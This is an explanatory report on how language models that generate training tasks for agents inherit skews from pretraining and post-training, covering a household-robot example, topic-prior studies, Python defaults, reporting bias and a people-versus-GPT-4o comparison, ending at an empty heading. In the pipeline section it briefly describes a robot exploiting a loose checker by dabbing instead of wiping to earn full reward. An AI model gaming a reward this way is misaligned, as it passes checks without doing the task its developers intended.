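# How pretraining shapes the tasks that language models propose for training agents

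## How a language model comes to set an agent's training tasks

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly observing its situation and acting on it. Agents improve by practising on tasks. For a long time, people wrote these tasks by hand or wrote rules that generated variations. Since 2023, researchers have given a growing share of this work to language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A language model in this role, called a *task generator*, proposes training tasks for an agent and often writes the simulated world and the scoring code too.

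A language model that proposes tasks has already learned from a huge amount of human text, which may skew the tasks it proposes. If it does, the agent will practise some things a lot and others hardly at all, without anyone having chosen that mix.

### Training, in a few terms

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with *pretraining*, in which they adjust a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large amount of data well. The data usually comes from the Internet, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). *Post-training* is all later adjustment of the weights, using curated examples and feedback, to fit the model to its intended work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more data, while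 recent gains come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain describe it this way in a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has seen so far. When the agent is a language model, its weights encode the policy.

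The *environment* is the world in which the agent acts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of hidden states, a set of permitted actions, a rule for how actions change the state and a rule for what the agent sees. The environment also contains a *reward function*, which returns a number for each action in each state. A *task* adds an instruction and a *checker*, the program or model that decides whether the agent completed it.

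Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected reward, where later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. J(π, c) denotes this expected reward on a task c. A developer who trains on many tasks in effect maximises Σ q(c) · J(π, c), where q(c) is the share of training that goes to task c. Because q is an input to the learning algorithm, whoever writes the tasks has a large influence on q.

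### Why hand-made tasks ran short

The most obvious reason to use a language model is the cost of human-written tasks. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that one task costs roughly $200 to $2,000, so a thousand would cost $200,000 to $2 million. One founder said that managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work was harder than finding them. A researcher at a smaller laboratory also worried about hired task writers, asking, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Some tasks sold as human work may therefore already reflect a model's tendencies.

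Robotics had a shortage of training tasks earlier. A robot can practise cheaply in simulation, but someone must first design the task, find or build the 3D objects, lay out the scene and write the reward. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) argued in *RoboGen* that this labour was holding back robot learning. When Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) surveyed hand-made robot benchmarks in *GenSim*, typical ones contained only tens to hundreds of tasks. Two years later, in *ReGen*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2025) still called building simulations labour-intensive.

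Hand-made tasks also become less useful as the agent improves. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt receives an advantage of (r − μ) / (σ + δ). Here r is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task's *learnability*, meaning how useful its difficulty is for training, is therefore highest when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task at around 70%. As an agent improves, it passes the tasks in a fixed collection too reliably to learn much from them, so its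 developers need new tasks suited to its current level. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, judged hand-made curricula impractical for this reason.

### Where models took over

The practice developed in 2023, in game worlds and simulated robots. In June, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to choose which tasks an agent should learn next in simple game worlds. In October, GenSim used GPT-4 to expand 10 human-made tabletop tasks for a robot arm to more than 100. In November, RoboGen covered tasks involving household objects, soft materials and walking robots. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had models write the simulated world and its reward function as code.

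Self-play on code followed in 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. The task generator is then called the *proposer*. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes coding problems and solves them. By 2026 the method was also used for terminal agents, which operate a computer by typing commands. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) produced 3,255 tasks without human annotation, and *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) produced 13,565.

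Developers had evidence that generated tasks helped. After pretraining in simulation on 70 GPT-4-generated tasks, a robot arm succeeded 62.5% of the time on 12 real-world tasks. Wang and colleagues report this as an increase of over 20% compared with pretraining on human-made tasks alone. But there were far fewer human-made tasks than generated ones, so the comparison doesn't show how the robot would have done after pretraining on 70 human-made tasks.

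### The loop, with a household robot

Suppose a company wants a robot that helps in people's homes, and an engineer asks a language model for 1,000 tasks to train the robot on in simulation. The company and its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The steps come from real systems, though not every system has all of them.

The loop starts with a proposal in words. The engineer's prompt names the robot, lists some objects and perhaps gives an example. RoboGen works much like this. The program samples an object from a fixed list that includes ovens, microwaves and dishwashers, and GPT-4 returns a task name, a description and any other objects the task needs. For a microwave, the paper gives the example "heat up a bowl of soup", in which the robot puts the bowl inside, closes the door and sets the timer. Our engineer might get tasks such as loading the dishwasher, setting the table and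 watering a plant, but perhaps not scraping dried porridge off a high chair or standing still because a toddler has wandered into the kitchen. Pretraining text influences this step most directly, since a proposal is itself text. Her prompt could also account for some of the skew. If her object list has a microwave but no laundry basket, a shortage of laundry tasks isn't evidence about the model.

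Next the model turns the description into code. In *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026), the code has to specify the objects, the range of starting positions and a success test that returns yes or no for any state of the simulator. "Put the mug in the dishwasher" is easy to convert, because the mug's coordinates either lie inside the rack or they don't. "Wipe the counter" needs a measurable substitute for cleanliness, perhaps the share of marked points that the sponge has touched. "Tidy the living room the way the family likes it" has no coordinates to test. The model might never produce working code for it, or might produce a much simpler task under the same name. The simplified task is harder to notice than a missing one, because its description still reads well.

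Then the system tests whether the code runs. If a build fails, Endless Terminals sends the error messages back to the model for up to three rounds, then discards the task. RoboPlayground also checks the physics by placing the objects directly in the finished arrangement, running the simulation with the robot idle, and requiring the success test to stay true. A task that fails goes to a repair step, which may move objects, loosen geometric limits or rewrite part of the success test. Repair can thus change what the agent practises. For example, "fold the fitted sheet" might become "bring two corners of a cloth within ten centimetres of each other".

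Testing can skew the mix of tasks even when the generator proposes the right mix. A generator's *proposal distribution* is how often it proposes each kind of task under a given prompt and set of examples. Suppose our engineer's generator proposes 50% moving solid objects, 30% handling cloth and liquids, and 20% adjusting to people in the room, which is exactly the mix she wants. If the code passes testing in 90%, 40% and 10% of cases respectively, 1,000 proposals leave 450, 120 and 20 working tasks, or about 76%, 20% and 3% of the total. In general, the share of kind c among working tasks is p(c) · a(c) / Σ p(k) · a(k), where p is the proposal distribution, a is the pass rate and the sum runs over all kinds k. If she keeps asking until she has 1,000 working tasks, roughly 34 of them will involve people, instead of the 200 she wanted.

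After the tests, tasks go through quality filters, which in many systems include a judgement of *interestingness*, meaning whether a task is new and worthwhile given the tasks already learned. In GenSim, a language model compares each new task with the existing library and votes on whether to add it. For the household robot, such a vote could remove the fortieth variant of wiping a surface. This is sensible if the variants teach nothing new, but a mistake if customers mostly want a robot that wipes surfaces reliably in many slightly different kitchens.

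Other filters select tasks by difficulty. Gandhi and colleagues had a strong model, OpenAI's o3, attempt each terminal task 16 times and discarded every task it never solved, about half of the candidates. This removes both broken tasks and sound tasks that were too hard for o3, without distinguishing between them. If an engineer filtered household tasks this way, the tasks that remained would depend on the solver. A solver that handled cloth badly would eliminate more of the laundry tasks.

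The agent then trains on the remaining tasks, and loose checkers harm its training by rewarding incorrect solutions. For example, if a wiping task only counts the points that a sponge has touched, a robot can earn full reward by dabbing. Ivison and colleagues had a second model audit their generated terminal tasks. It marked 76.4% as having checkers too weak to enforce the correct solution, and the team added a repair pass.

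Finally, the system stores the result in an *archive*, the record of earlier tasks, and the generator sees examples from it when it proposes the next one. GenSim's library supplies old descriptions to the proposal step and old code to the coding step. If three-quarters of the household archive is about moving solid objects, drawing examples from it may make the next batch even more lopsided. GenSim's prompt partly counteracts this by calling for a task sufficiently different from the existing ones. Finding out which effect is stronger requires running the loop and counting the kinds of tasks it produces.

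### Two suspected preferences

Calling these leanings "preferences" means that the model proposes or approves some kinds of task more often than others. It implies nothing about what the model feels.

The *interest hypothesis* is that generators favour tasks that people find interesting, because they learned from what people write. Zhang and colleagues saw this as an advantage, arguing that models "already internalize human concepts of interestingness" because humans write about what interests or bores them. In their three simulated domains, agents learned better when a model chose interesting tasks than when tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. That is decent evidence that the model's choices are useful, but it doesn't show that people would have made the same ones, and it doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. If people given the same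 request proposed a clearly different mix of tasks, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

The *code hypothesis* is that generators lean towards tasks that are easy to write and check as code. The evidence so far is mostly circumstantial. The *Absolute Zero* team chose code partly because a program can verify the answers. Mathematics and coding came first in the commercial market for training tasks, and Barber and Denain's interviewees described them as the most plentiful. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades where they are not. This evidence only concerns what people decide to build and which tasks survive checking. As the arithmetic above shows, a household robot could still end up with mostly mug tasks even if the generator proposed tasks involving cloth and toddlers in fair proportion. If the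 generator itself leans towards code, the lean should also appear in tasks it proposes in plain words, without being asked for code.

Some tasks can help distinguish the two hypotheses. Calming a frightened dog during a thunderstorm makes a good story but would be very hard to code, while moving a mug to a rack from a slightly different spot is dull but trivial to code. If interest dominates, the dog task should appear more often than a household's needs would justify, and if ease of coding dominates, the mug task should. Interest could also dominate at one step of the loop and ease of coding at another.

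How much either preference matters depends on *transfer*, the improvement on one kind of task from training on another. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), a model explores a set of tools, then writes both a task and its checker. The researchers concede that these tasks might not match real ones, but they expect training to help as long as the two sets share skills. Practice with mugs could plausibly help the household robot handle plates, but it is much less clear that any amount of it would teach the robot to wait for a toddler.

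## What a generator's prior is and where it comes from

If the household robot never practises waiting for a toddler, the generator's pretraining is only one possible reason. The engineer's prompt, her example tasks, the model's post-training or the simulator could also produce this gap. Telling these causes apart requires defining what the generator contributes before anyone gives it instructions.

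### Defining the prior

Write the proposal distribution as p(c | x, E), where c is a kind of task, x the prompt and E the example tasks. The *prior* is the part of this distribution that the model brings with it from training, before prompts, examples or feedback move it. Nobody can observe the prior directly, because a language model produces text by continuing some input, and any input pushes the output in some direction. The practical substitute is to write n prompts that favour no particular kind of task, leave out the examples and average the results:

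prior(c) ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(c | xᵢ, no examples)

Suppose 70% of the tasks generated from the engineer's real prompt involve moving solid objects, but twenty bare requests for a robot task, each worded differently, average 55%. The model's prior for solid objects is then about 55%, and her prompt and examples added the other 15 points. Either number shows a skew only if it differs from the share of her customers' chores that involve solid objects. If that share is 55%, the generator has a strong prior and no skew.

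The estimate also depends on which prompt wordings are averaged, so two researchers using different prompts can get different priors for the same model.

### Four other reasons for a lopsided list

The prompt, the examples and the simulator are not part of the model's weights. Post-training changes the weights, so the prior as defined above includes its effect. To attribute a feature of the prior to pretraining, one has to separate its effect from that of post-training.

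A prompt can suggest a topic without naming one. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models short openings that mention no subject. After phrases like "This paper discusses", the models wrote more about medicine and biology. After "Let's think step by step." or "Well,", they wrote mostly about other subjects, and mathematics and programming were among the most common. "Let's think step by step." is typical of worked solutions to maths problems, which makes a maths continuation more likely. That can't be the whole explanation, because mathematics and programming were also among the most common subjects after prompts made only of punctuation. The engineer's prompt could have a similar effect if it contains a word like "simulation", which mostly appears in technical writing.

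When example tasks come from the generator's own archive, their effect is hard to separate from the prior's. If the prior filled the archive with solid-object tasks, an engineer who looks only at the tenth batch would attribute its solid-object tasks to the examples. She could check by restarting with an empty archive or one that somebody else wrote.

The effect of post-training is harder to isolate. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave chat versions of Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote a user's question themselves. In the dataset from the larger model, over half of the questions asked for information. The models were trained on the marker during post-training, but the questions alone don't show whether they learned what to ask then or during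 pretraining. The method also works on models whose developers masked the questions during post-training, meaning that they corrected the model's errors only in the answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models still retain an implicit memory of the questions. Pretraining may also have supplied many of the questions, with post-training only attaching them to the marker.

If the generator proposes a toddler task and the build fails, the simulator's limits are easy to spot in a log of raw proposals. But the generator might never propose the toddler if the engineer's prompt lists what the simulator supports, or if the simulator's documentation was in the pretraining data. The log would then look like that of a model with a low prior for toddlers. Asking the same model for household tasks in plain words, with no mention of simulation, would help distinguish the two cases.

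### What models write when nobody sets a topic

Kwon and Zou came close to measuring a prior in this sense, but they measured free text, not task proposals. They tested 16 openly available models with between 3 billion and 671 billion weights: two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, two from DeepSeek, five of Meta's Llama models and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because the models were open, no hidden instructions from a provider could affect the output.

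The 36 prompts came in six styles, including conversational openers ("Actually,"), vague statements ("I want to talk about something.") and bare punctuation. For each text, a model received a randomly chosen prompt and continued it for up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The dataset contains 256,000 texts, 16,000 from each model. The prompts were given without a *chat template*, the markers that normally mark who is speaking in a chat model's input.

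Some texts degenerated into repetition, so the researchers cut them off where the repetition began. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled each text with a subject and a narrower topic. After dropping the 3.8% of texts that it failed to label, the researchers found 123 subjects with at least 50 texts each, including law, fashion, cooking and archaeology. The models' output was broad, but the four model families concentrated on very different things.

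| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert | Other leanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% (27.1% + 24.6%) | under 0.05% | 68.2% | Algorithm design, number theory |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% | Fortran |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) |

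A GPT-OSS model labelled its own family's output, which may have biased the results. Kwon and Zou therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 of the texts. All three labellers agreed on the subject of only 63% of these texts, and they often disagreed because a text could count as either medicine or biology. But with every labeller, mathematics and programming together made up more than 50% of GPT-OSS's texts, and their share was lowest in Llama's. Randomly splitting the prompts into halves also barely changed the results. The differences between families therefore seem reliable, though the exact percentages depend on the labeller.

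The chat template greatly narrowed the models' outputs. With it, models often answered a neutral prompt with a short clarifying question, such as what the user would like to think through. In a separate test, 14 models each wrote 50 responses to "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, most of the metaphors were about rivers or weavers. Without it, models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Developers usually call a chat model through its template, so a working task generator probably has a narrower range than Kwon and Zou measured.

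They also argue that the topics a model writes about most are a poor guide to what it does well. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any family, yet they say it isn't necessarily worse at legal tasks. The support for this is thin, because it is a single example and the reference they cite is a 2023 legal benchmark that is older than GPT-OSS. The general point is still plausible, because a specific request can draw out knowledge that a vague prompt doesn't. If it holds for task generators, a model could be able to write good tasks about toddlers but almost never propose one. Testing how well it writes such tasks on request wouldn't show how rarely it proposes them.

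### Does the prior come from internet text?

Some of a generator's prior clearly comes from its pretraining data. When Llama models fell into repetition, they sometimes produced links to personal social media accounts, and one text contained Facebook and Instagram links that still worked. Mathematics and programming also ranked among the top five subjects in every model family, which Kwon and Zou tentatively attribute to the amount of such material in the training data.

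Developers' choices about training data probably matter a lot, including how much code, how many exams and how many practice problems they use. If the models had learned only from the same Internet text, the model families should resemble each other much more than they do. GPT-OSS wrote more than twice as much mathematics and programming as Qwen, and it is hard to believe that these subjects make up half of what people write online. Kwon and Zou hypothesize that Qwen's multiple-choice questions come from heavy use of exam material, but they didn't test this against the data.

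The prior may also come from post-training. This experiment can't rule that out, because all 16 models had been post-trained and leaving out the chat template doesn't undo it. Polite phrases such as "let me know" appeared in about 27% of GPT-OSS's repetitive texts and 28% of Qwen's. These phrases occur in ordinary emails, but chat assistants also learn to write them.

Comparisons within model families give mixed evidence. Two versions of Qwen3-235B, one tuned for ordinary instructions and one for long reasoning, had very similar subject mixes (0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical), so that difference in post-training had little effect on topics. DeepSeek's two models were the exception. They have the same number of weights, but their subject mixes were noticeably less alike.

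Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, ran an experiment closer to task generation. They had several models generate 1,000 queries each without any examples, then measured the diversity of the queries with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of thing a set contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. They attribute the differences to "model-specific pretraining priors", but the models also differ in post-training, so the comparison only shows that each model has its own prior.

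### Swapping the post-training

*Cross-tuning* can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Researchers take two pretrained models and two post-training datasets and train every combination. Post-training is the main cause of the models' behavior if those that share a dataset behave alike, and pretraining is the main cause if those that share a pretrained model do.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. A typical test asks a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should be more than 74%. If the model gives higher answers in the second case, it shows an anchoring bias. Itzhak and colleagues gave each model a profile of 32 such biases, each scored from −1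 to 1.

The study finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. It repeated each combination with three random seeds, because chance during training also changes the scores a little. The profiles were then grouped by pretrained model and by dataset, and each grouping was given a silhouette score, which is higher when groups are tighter and better separated. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, against 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Clustering the profiles without labels produced almost the same groups as sorting them by pretrained model. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

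In one test of whether beliefs interfere with logic, neither pretrained model showed much bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their usual post-training, OLMo moved to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50, and most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of their pretrained model. So post-training brought out the bias, but pretraining largely determined its direction. If task preferences work the same way, measuring a base model alone could miss them.

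This finding should be applied to task generators with caution. A silhouette score of 0.104 is higher than the alternatives but still indicates heavily overlapping groups. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of tuning that takes less compute and restricts how the model can change, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Most importantly, they studied biases in judgement, not task proposals. Neither dataset involves reinforcement learning on large numbers of maths and coding problems, which could plausibly change the topics a generator proposes most often much more than it changes an anchoring bias. A direct test would be to cross-tune two generators, ask all four versions for household tasks and count the kinds each proposes.

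### Replacing Python with an artificial language

Another way to isolate the prior is to keep the model and take away the familiar material. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does this for self-play on code, in which the proposer writes a short program with an input and the solver predicts the output. It compares the usual Python task with a twin that has the same structure but uses a small artificial language with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two integer variables. The model can't have seen programs in this language during pretraining.

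The researchers varied the *gate*, which admitted either only programs that ran properly and gave a consistent output, or almost everything. They also varied the solver's reward, which came either from checking its answer against the program's real output or from counting how many of its 16 attempts agreed. A third variable, how the proposer's reward measured difficulty, mattered less. The table gives the solver's accuracy on held-out problems.

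| Condition | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Gate on, either reward | 0.67–0.71 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Gate off, answers checked against real output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Gate off, reward for agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the gate, every Python run collapsed. In the artificial language, only the runs with a reward for agreement between the solver's attempts did. Collapse under this reward therefore doesn't depend on familiarity with Python. Once the attempts converge on one answer, right or wrong, the reward is at its maximum, so nothing pushes the solver back towards the correct answer.

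The other kind of collapse disappeared when the artificial language replaced Python, but this shouldn't be credited to the language being less familiar, because the switch also removed programs with ambiguous outputs and errors from running real Python code. Pu and colleagues blame the ambiguous outputs. Without the gate, the Python proposer wrote programs whose results depended on random ordering or on how the computer displays decimals, and the solver couldn't learn from checking answers against them. This explanation fits the data well, since the artificial language always returns a single whole number.

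They also describe the twin as having no pretraining prior, which seems too strong. Before training, the model solved about half of the test problems in the artificial language. The language's operators have English names and do ordinary arithmetic, so the model could use much of what it already knew. The twin removes the model's familiarity with one language's syntax, but much less of the underlying knowledge.

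When the gate was off and the solver earned reward for agreement among its attempts, the solver collapsed faster on the Python task if the proposer's reward used real outputs than if it used the proposer's own claimed answers. Pu and colleagues explain that rewarding the proposer on real outputs led it to write cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could agree more easily. Letting 20% of faulty programs through the gate was harmless, with accuracy on the Python task still at 0.651, but at 40% accuracy fell to 0.004.

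Pu and colleagues conclude that the prior shapes which wrong behaviour training drifts towards, while the gate determines whether it gets there. Their experiment shows when training breaks down, but not which tasks a proposer prefers. Adapting it to measure those preferences would require a twin language that can express the same tasks as Python. If a proposer wrote as many sorting problems in both languages, its preference would be for sorting itself, and if the mix of tasks changed, part of its preference would be for whatever is familiar in Python.

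### Do proposers favour clean, familiar tasks?

Yu and colleagues make a stronger claim about self-play on tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing. They say the proposer tends to favour "structurally clean and familiar tasks" that match its pretraining, and to neglect rare but demanding material such as subtle metaphors or logical paradoxes. This is close to the central worry about task generators.

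The only source they cite for it is *Magpie*, whose main analysis gives little support. Creative writing was the second most common type of question the Llama models wrote, after requests for information, and Xu and colleagues say the overall mix matches what human users ask for. They report that the questions covered the full range of three earlier datasets and more, but language models had written much of those too, so this doesn't show that the questions were as varied as people's. The analysis sorts questions by type, difficulty and quality, but doesn't measure how often metaphors or paradoxes appear.

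Yu and colleagues' own experiment measures how varied the queries are, and finds that adding example tasks usually makes them more varied, but it doesn't measure whether they are clean or familiar. Kwon and Zou's data suggest that familiar tasks can still be demanding. GPT-OSS's competition-style algorithm problems are very clean and familiar, yet most of its programming texts were at an advanced or expert level.

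The claim may well be right, because language models produce likely text more often than unlikely text, but it is still a hypothesis. A fair test would collect the same kind of task from people and from a generator, then compare the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to the two sets.

### The default to Python

There is much better evidence for one narrow preference, which is that language models tend to write Python when nobody specifies a language. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models, 100 times per project, to write the initial code for five projects in which Python is a poor choice, including a low-latency trading platform and a system-level application. Python was the most common language in 58% of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, although Rust suits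 such work. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the current figure could be quite different.

The models showed the same habit when choosing libraries. Responses used the numerical library NumPy in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. The prompt required some external library, but the researchers found similar preferences when they relaxed this requirement.

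It is less clear which stage of training produces the default. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained code models with their post-trained versions. They measured the gap between a model's leaning towards another language after a label for that language and its leaning towards Python after a Python label. The gap was larger after post-training in all 15 combinations of model and language, by 12% on average. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the preference survives post-training and grows stronger. But the prompts named the language, so the larger gap could just mean that the post-trained models follow labels more firmly.

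They therefore also tried ten plain requests with no label. In 12 of the 15 combinations the models still leaned towards Python, but usually much more weakly. On a scale where −1 means the model is certain to begin with Python syntax, CodeLlama-7B scored about −0.01 against Rust and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B about −0.39. Kumar and colleagues think the most likely cause is the large share of Python in the training code, and Twist and colleagues list post-training as another possible cause. Neither team tested these explanations.

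Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best languages for each project, and the rankings only weakly predicted which languages the same models used in their code. This could matter for task generators, which often describe a task in words before building it. An engineer might ask a generator which language a trading system needs, get a sensible answer, and still receive a training environment written in Python.

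## Whether models propose the tasks people would choose

A generator's default to Python affects how it builds a task. Whether people would have chosen that task is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the proposed tasks are compared with.

### Three meanings of "human-centric"

Calling a generator's tasks "human-centric" could mean that they resemble what people do, choose to do, or write about.

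Time-use surveys measure what people do. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 4,307 people in the American Time Use Survey. The respondents averaged 578 minutes a day on sleep and personal care, 266 on leisure, 247 on work and 349 on everything else.

Researchers usually divide activities into productive ones (such as paid work), maintenance and leisure. *Fragmented Moments, Balanced Choices* (2024) describes the productive and maintenance activities as duties. On that reading, only the 266 minutes of leisure in such a day, less than a fifth of it, show what people choose to do.

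What people write about also differs from what they do. Someone might scrub the bath every week, watch television most evenings and post online only about a trip to Iceland.

The engineer with the household robot instead needs to know what people want help with. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI assistants, considered weighting tasks by the time people spend on them. But an assistant can't sleep or eat for anyone, so *LifeVal* also surveyed 3,837 people about what they would pay for. Few people would choose to spend an afternoon scrubbing a bath, so many might pay for a robot that does it.

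### What text leaves out

*Reporting bias* is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) documented it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

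Gordon and Van Durme argue that writers leave out what readers already know and favour what readers will find interesting. Some knowledge is rarely written down because people learn it by handling things before they can talk. One of Gordon and Van Durme's examples is that you can't grab something that is out of reach, which a robot also has to learn.

Let d(c) be how often people do activity c, and w(c) the chance that someone writes about it on any one occasion. Its share of the text is then

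t(c) = d(c) · w(c) / Σ d(k) · w(k)

Suppose a family wipes its kitchen counter 700 times a year and holds one birthday party. If people write about one wiping in 100,000 and one party in 50, the party appears in text almost three times as often as the wiping. Pretraining adjusts a model to match how often things appear in text, and nothing in it directly pushes the model towards how often people do them. If the model's prior simply followed the text, the tasks it generated would match what people write about, and would match what people do or choose only where that coincides with what they write about.

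A model could correct for this, because text contains indirect evidence about ordinary life. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested whether early language models did so. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 filled in sentences such as "The person is ___", and their scores for each action were compared with how often it happens. The models did better than raw web counts on some common actions, including eating and blinking, but they exaggerated rare events, such as dying, even more than the web text did. Overall, the models were further from the real frequencies than the web counts were. They scored 3.08 to 3.77, compared with 2.94 for the web counts, on a measure where zero means a perfect match.

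Those models are tiny by current standards, and a current chatbot would certainly say that people breathe more often than they murder. But it still might not propose tasks in proportion to how often people do them.

More text of the same kind probably won't fix the problem either. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions used to train models to connect images with language. People write "at the game today!" under a photo rather than counting the people standing behind the field. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection described where things are in relation to each other. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages didn't produce the missing skills. People did write such details when instructions asked for them. These findings are about captions and apply to task proposals only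 by analogy.

Models differ in how well they reproduce the way people spend a normal day. Qi and colleagues gave five models the age, earnings, race and other traits of each survey respondent and asked them to divide up 24 hours. They scored how closely the effects of those traits on the models' answers matched their effects on people's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude 3.7 scored 0.78 for work, while Qwen-2.5 scored below zero for work, leisure and sleep.

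*Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) found that simulated people without time-use data spent much of the day on biological needs and almost none working. With the data, their days looked much more realistic. Reporting bias doesn't predict the focus on biological needs, since eating and sleeping are very ordinary activities. The design of the simulation may be responsible, because the agents reasoned from their needs.

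### People and GPT-4o in the same living room

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of human and machine proposals. They recruited 180 people online and excluded four for meaningless answers, leaving 176. They showed each participant a list of living-room objects and asked them to imagine being in the room and to use the objects "to pass the time". Participants had to write at least three tasks, each with a title, the objects needed, a description, the setup, a goal and a scoring system.

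Some participants saw a list of 32 objects, and others saw 25, without the seven most obviously entertaining ones, such as dice and a basketball. Half of the lists included a person and the other half a mannequin, to test whether people would make up tasks for company.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same exercise in two versions. The "raw" version received only the instructions, while the "matched" version also received one participant's psychological profile, including scores for personal values and for how systematically or intuitively that person thinks. If GPT-4o differed from people only because it lacked information about them, the profile should have narrowed the gap.

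The researchers grouped all 1,718 tasks by topic with a clustering program.

| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Multiplayer, in rooms with another person | 58% | 29% | 24% |

Mental and artistic activities made up 74% of the matched version's tasks, whereas people produced a fairly even mix of physical, household and mental ones. The profiles barely helped, raising the household share by two percentage points and making multiplayer tasks slightly rarer. People's values affected what they wrote, since those who scored higher on openness to change wrote tasks that others found more novel and more fun. GPT-4o didn't reproduce such patterns even when it had the scores.

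Lu and colleagues conclude that describing someone's values in a prompt is no substitute for having values that regulate behaviour. A simpler explanation of their result is that the profile contained the wrong information. A score for openness to change doesn't show that someone likes to nap on the sofa, and a paragraph about thinking styles might even push a model towards proposing thinking games. A profile listing what the person did last weekend would be a fairer test. Time-use data improved simulated routines, which suggests that such a profile could work better, although simulating a day differs from proposing a task.

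In a second experiment, 75 new participants rated tasks without knowing who or what had written them. They found the matched version's tasks more mentally demanding and less physical than people's, with less use of the arms and lower body. They also rated GPT-4o's tasks as more novel and more fun.

The result for fun was the weaker of the two, and the design of the comparison favoured GPT-4o. Raters saw all 575 human tasks but only the first task GPT-4o wrote for each profile. Participants wrote 3.3 tasks each on average, barely above the minimum, so many of the human tasks were probably third ideas from people who wanted to finish. The raters were also aged 18 to 31, while the people who wrote tasks were aged 18 to 65.

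The results for the interest hypothesis depend on how interest is measured. GPT-4o's proposals were far from what people proposed themselves, but they did at least as well as people's proposals when judged by what people enjoy reading about. A generator could therefore pass a check in which humans rate its tasks and still produce a mix that humans would never have proposed.

### How far the living-room result reaches

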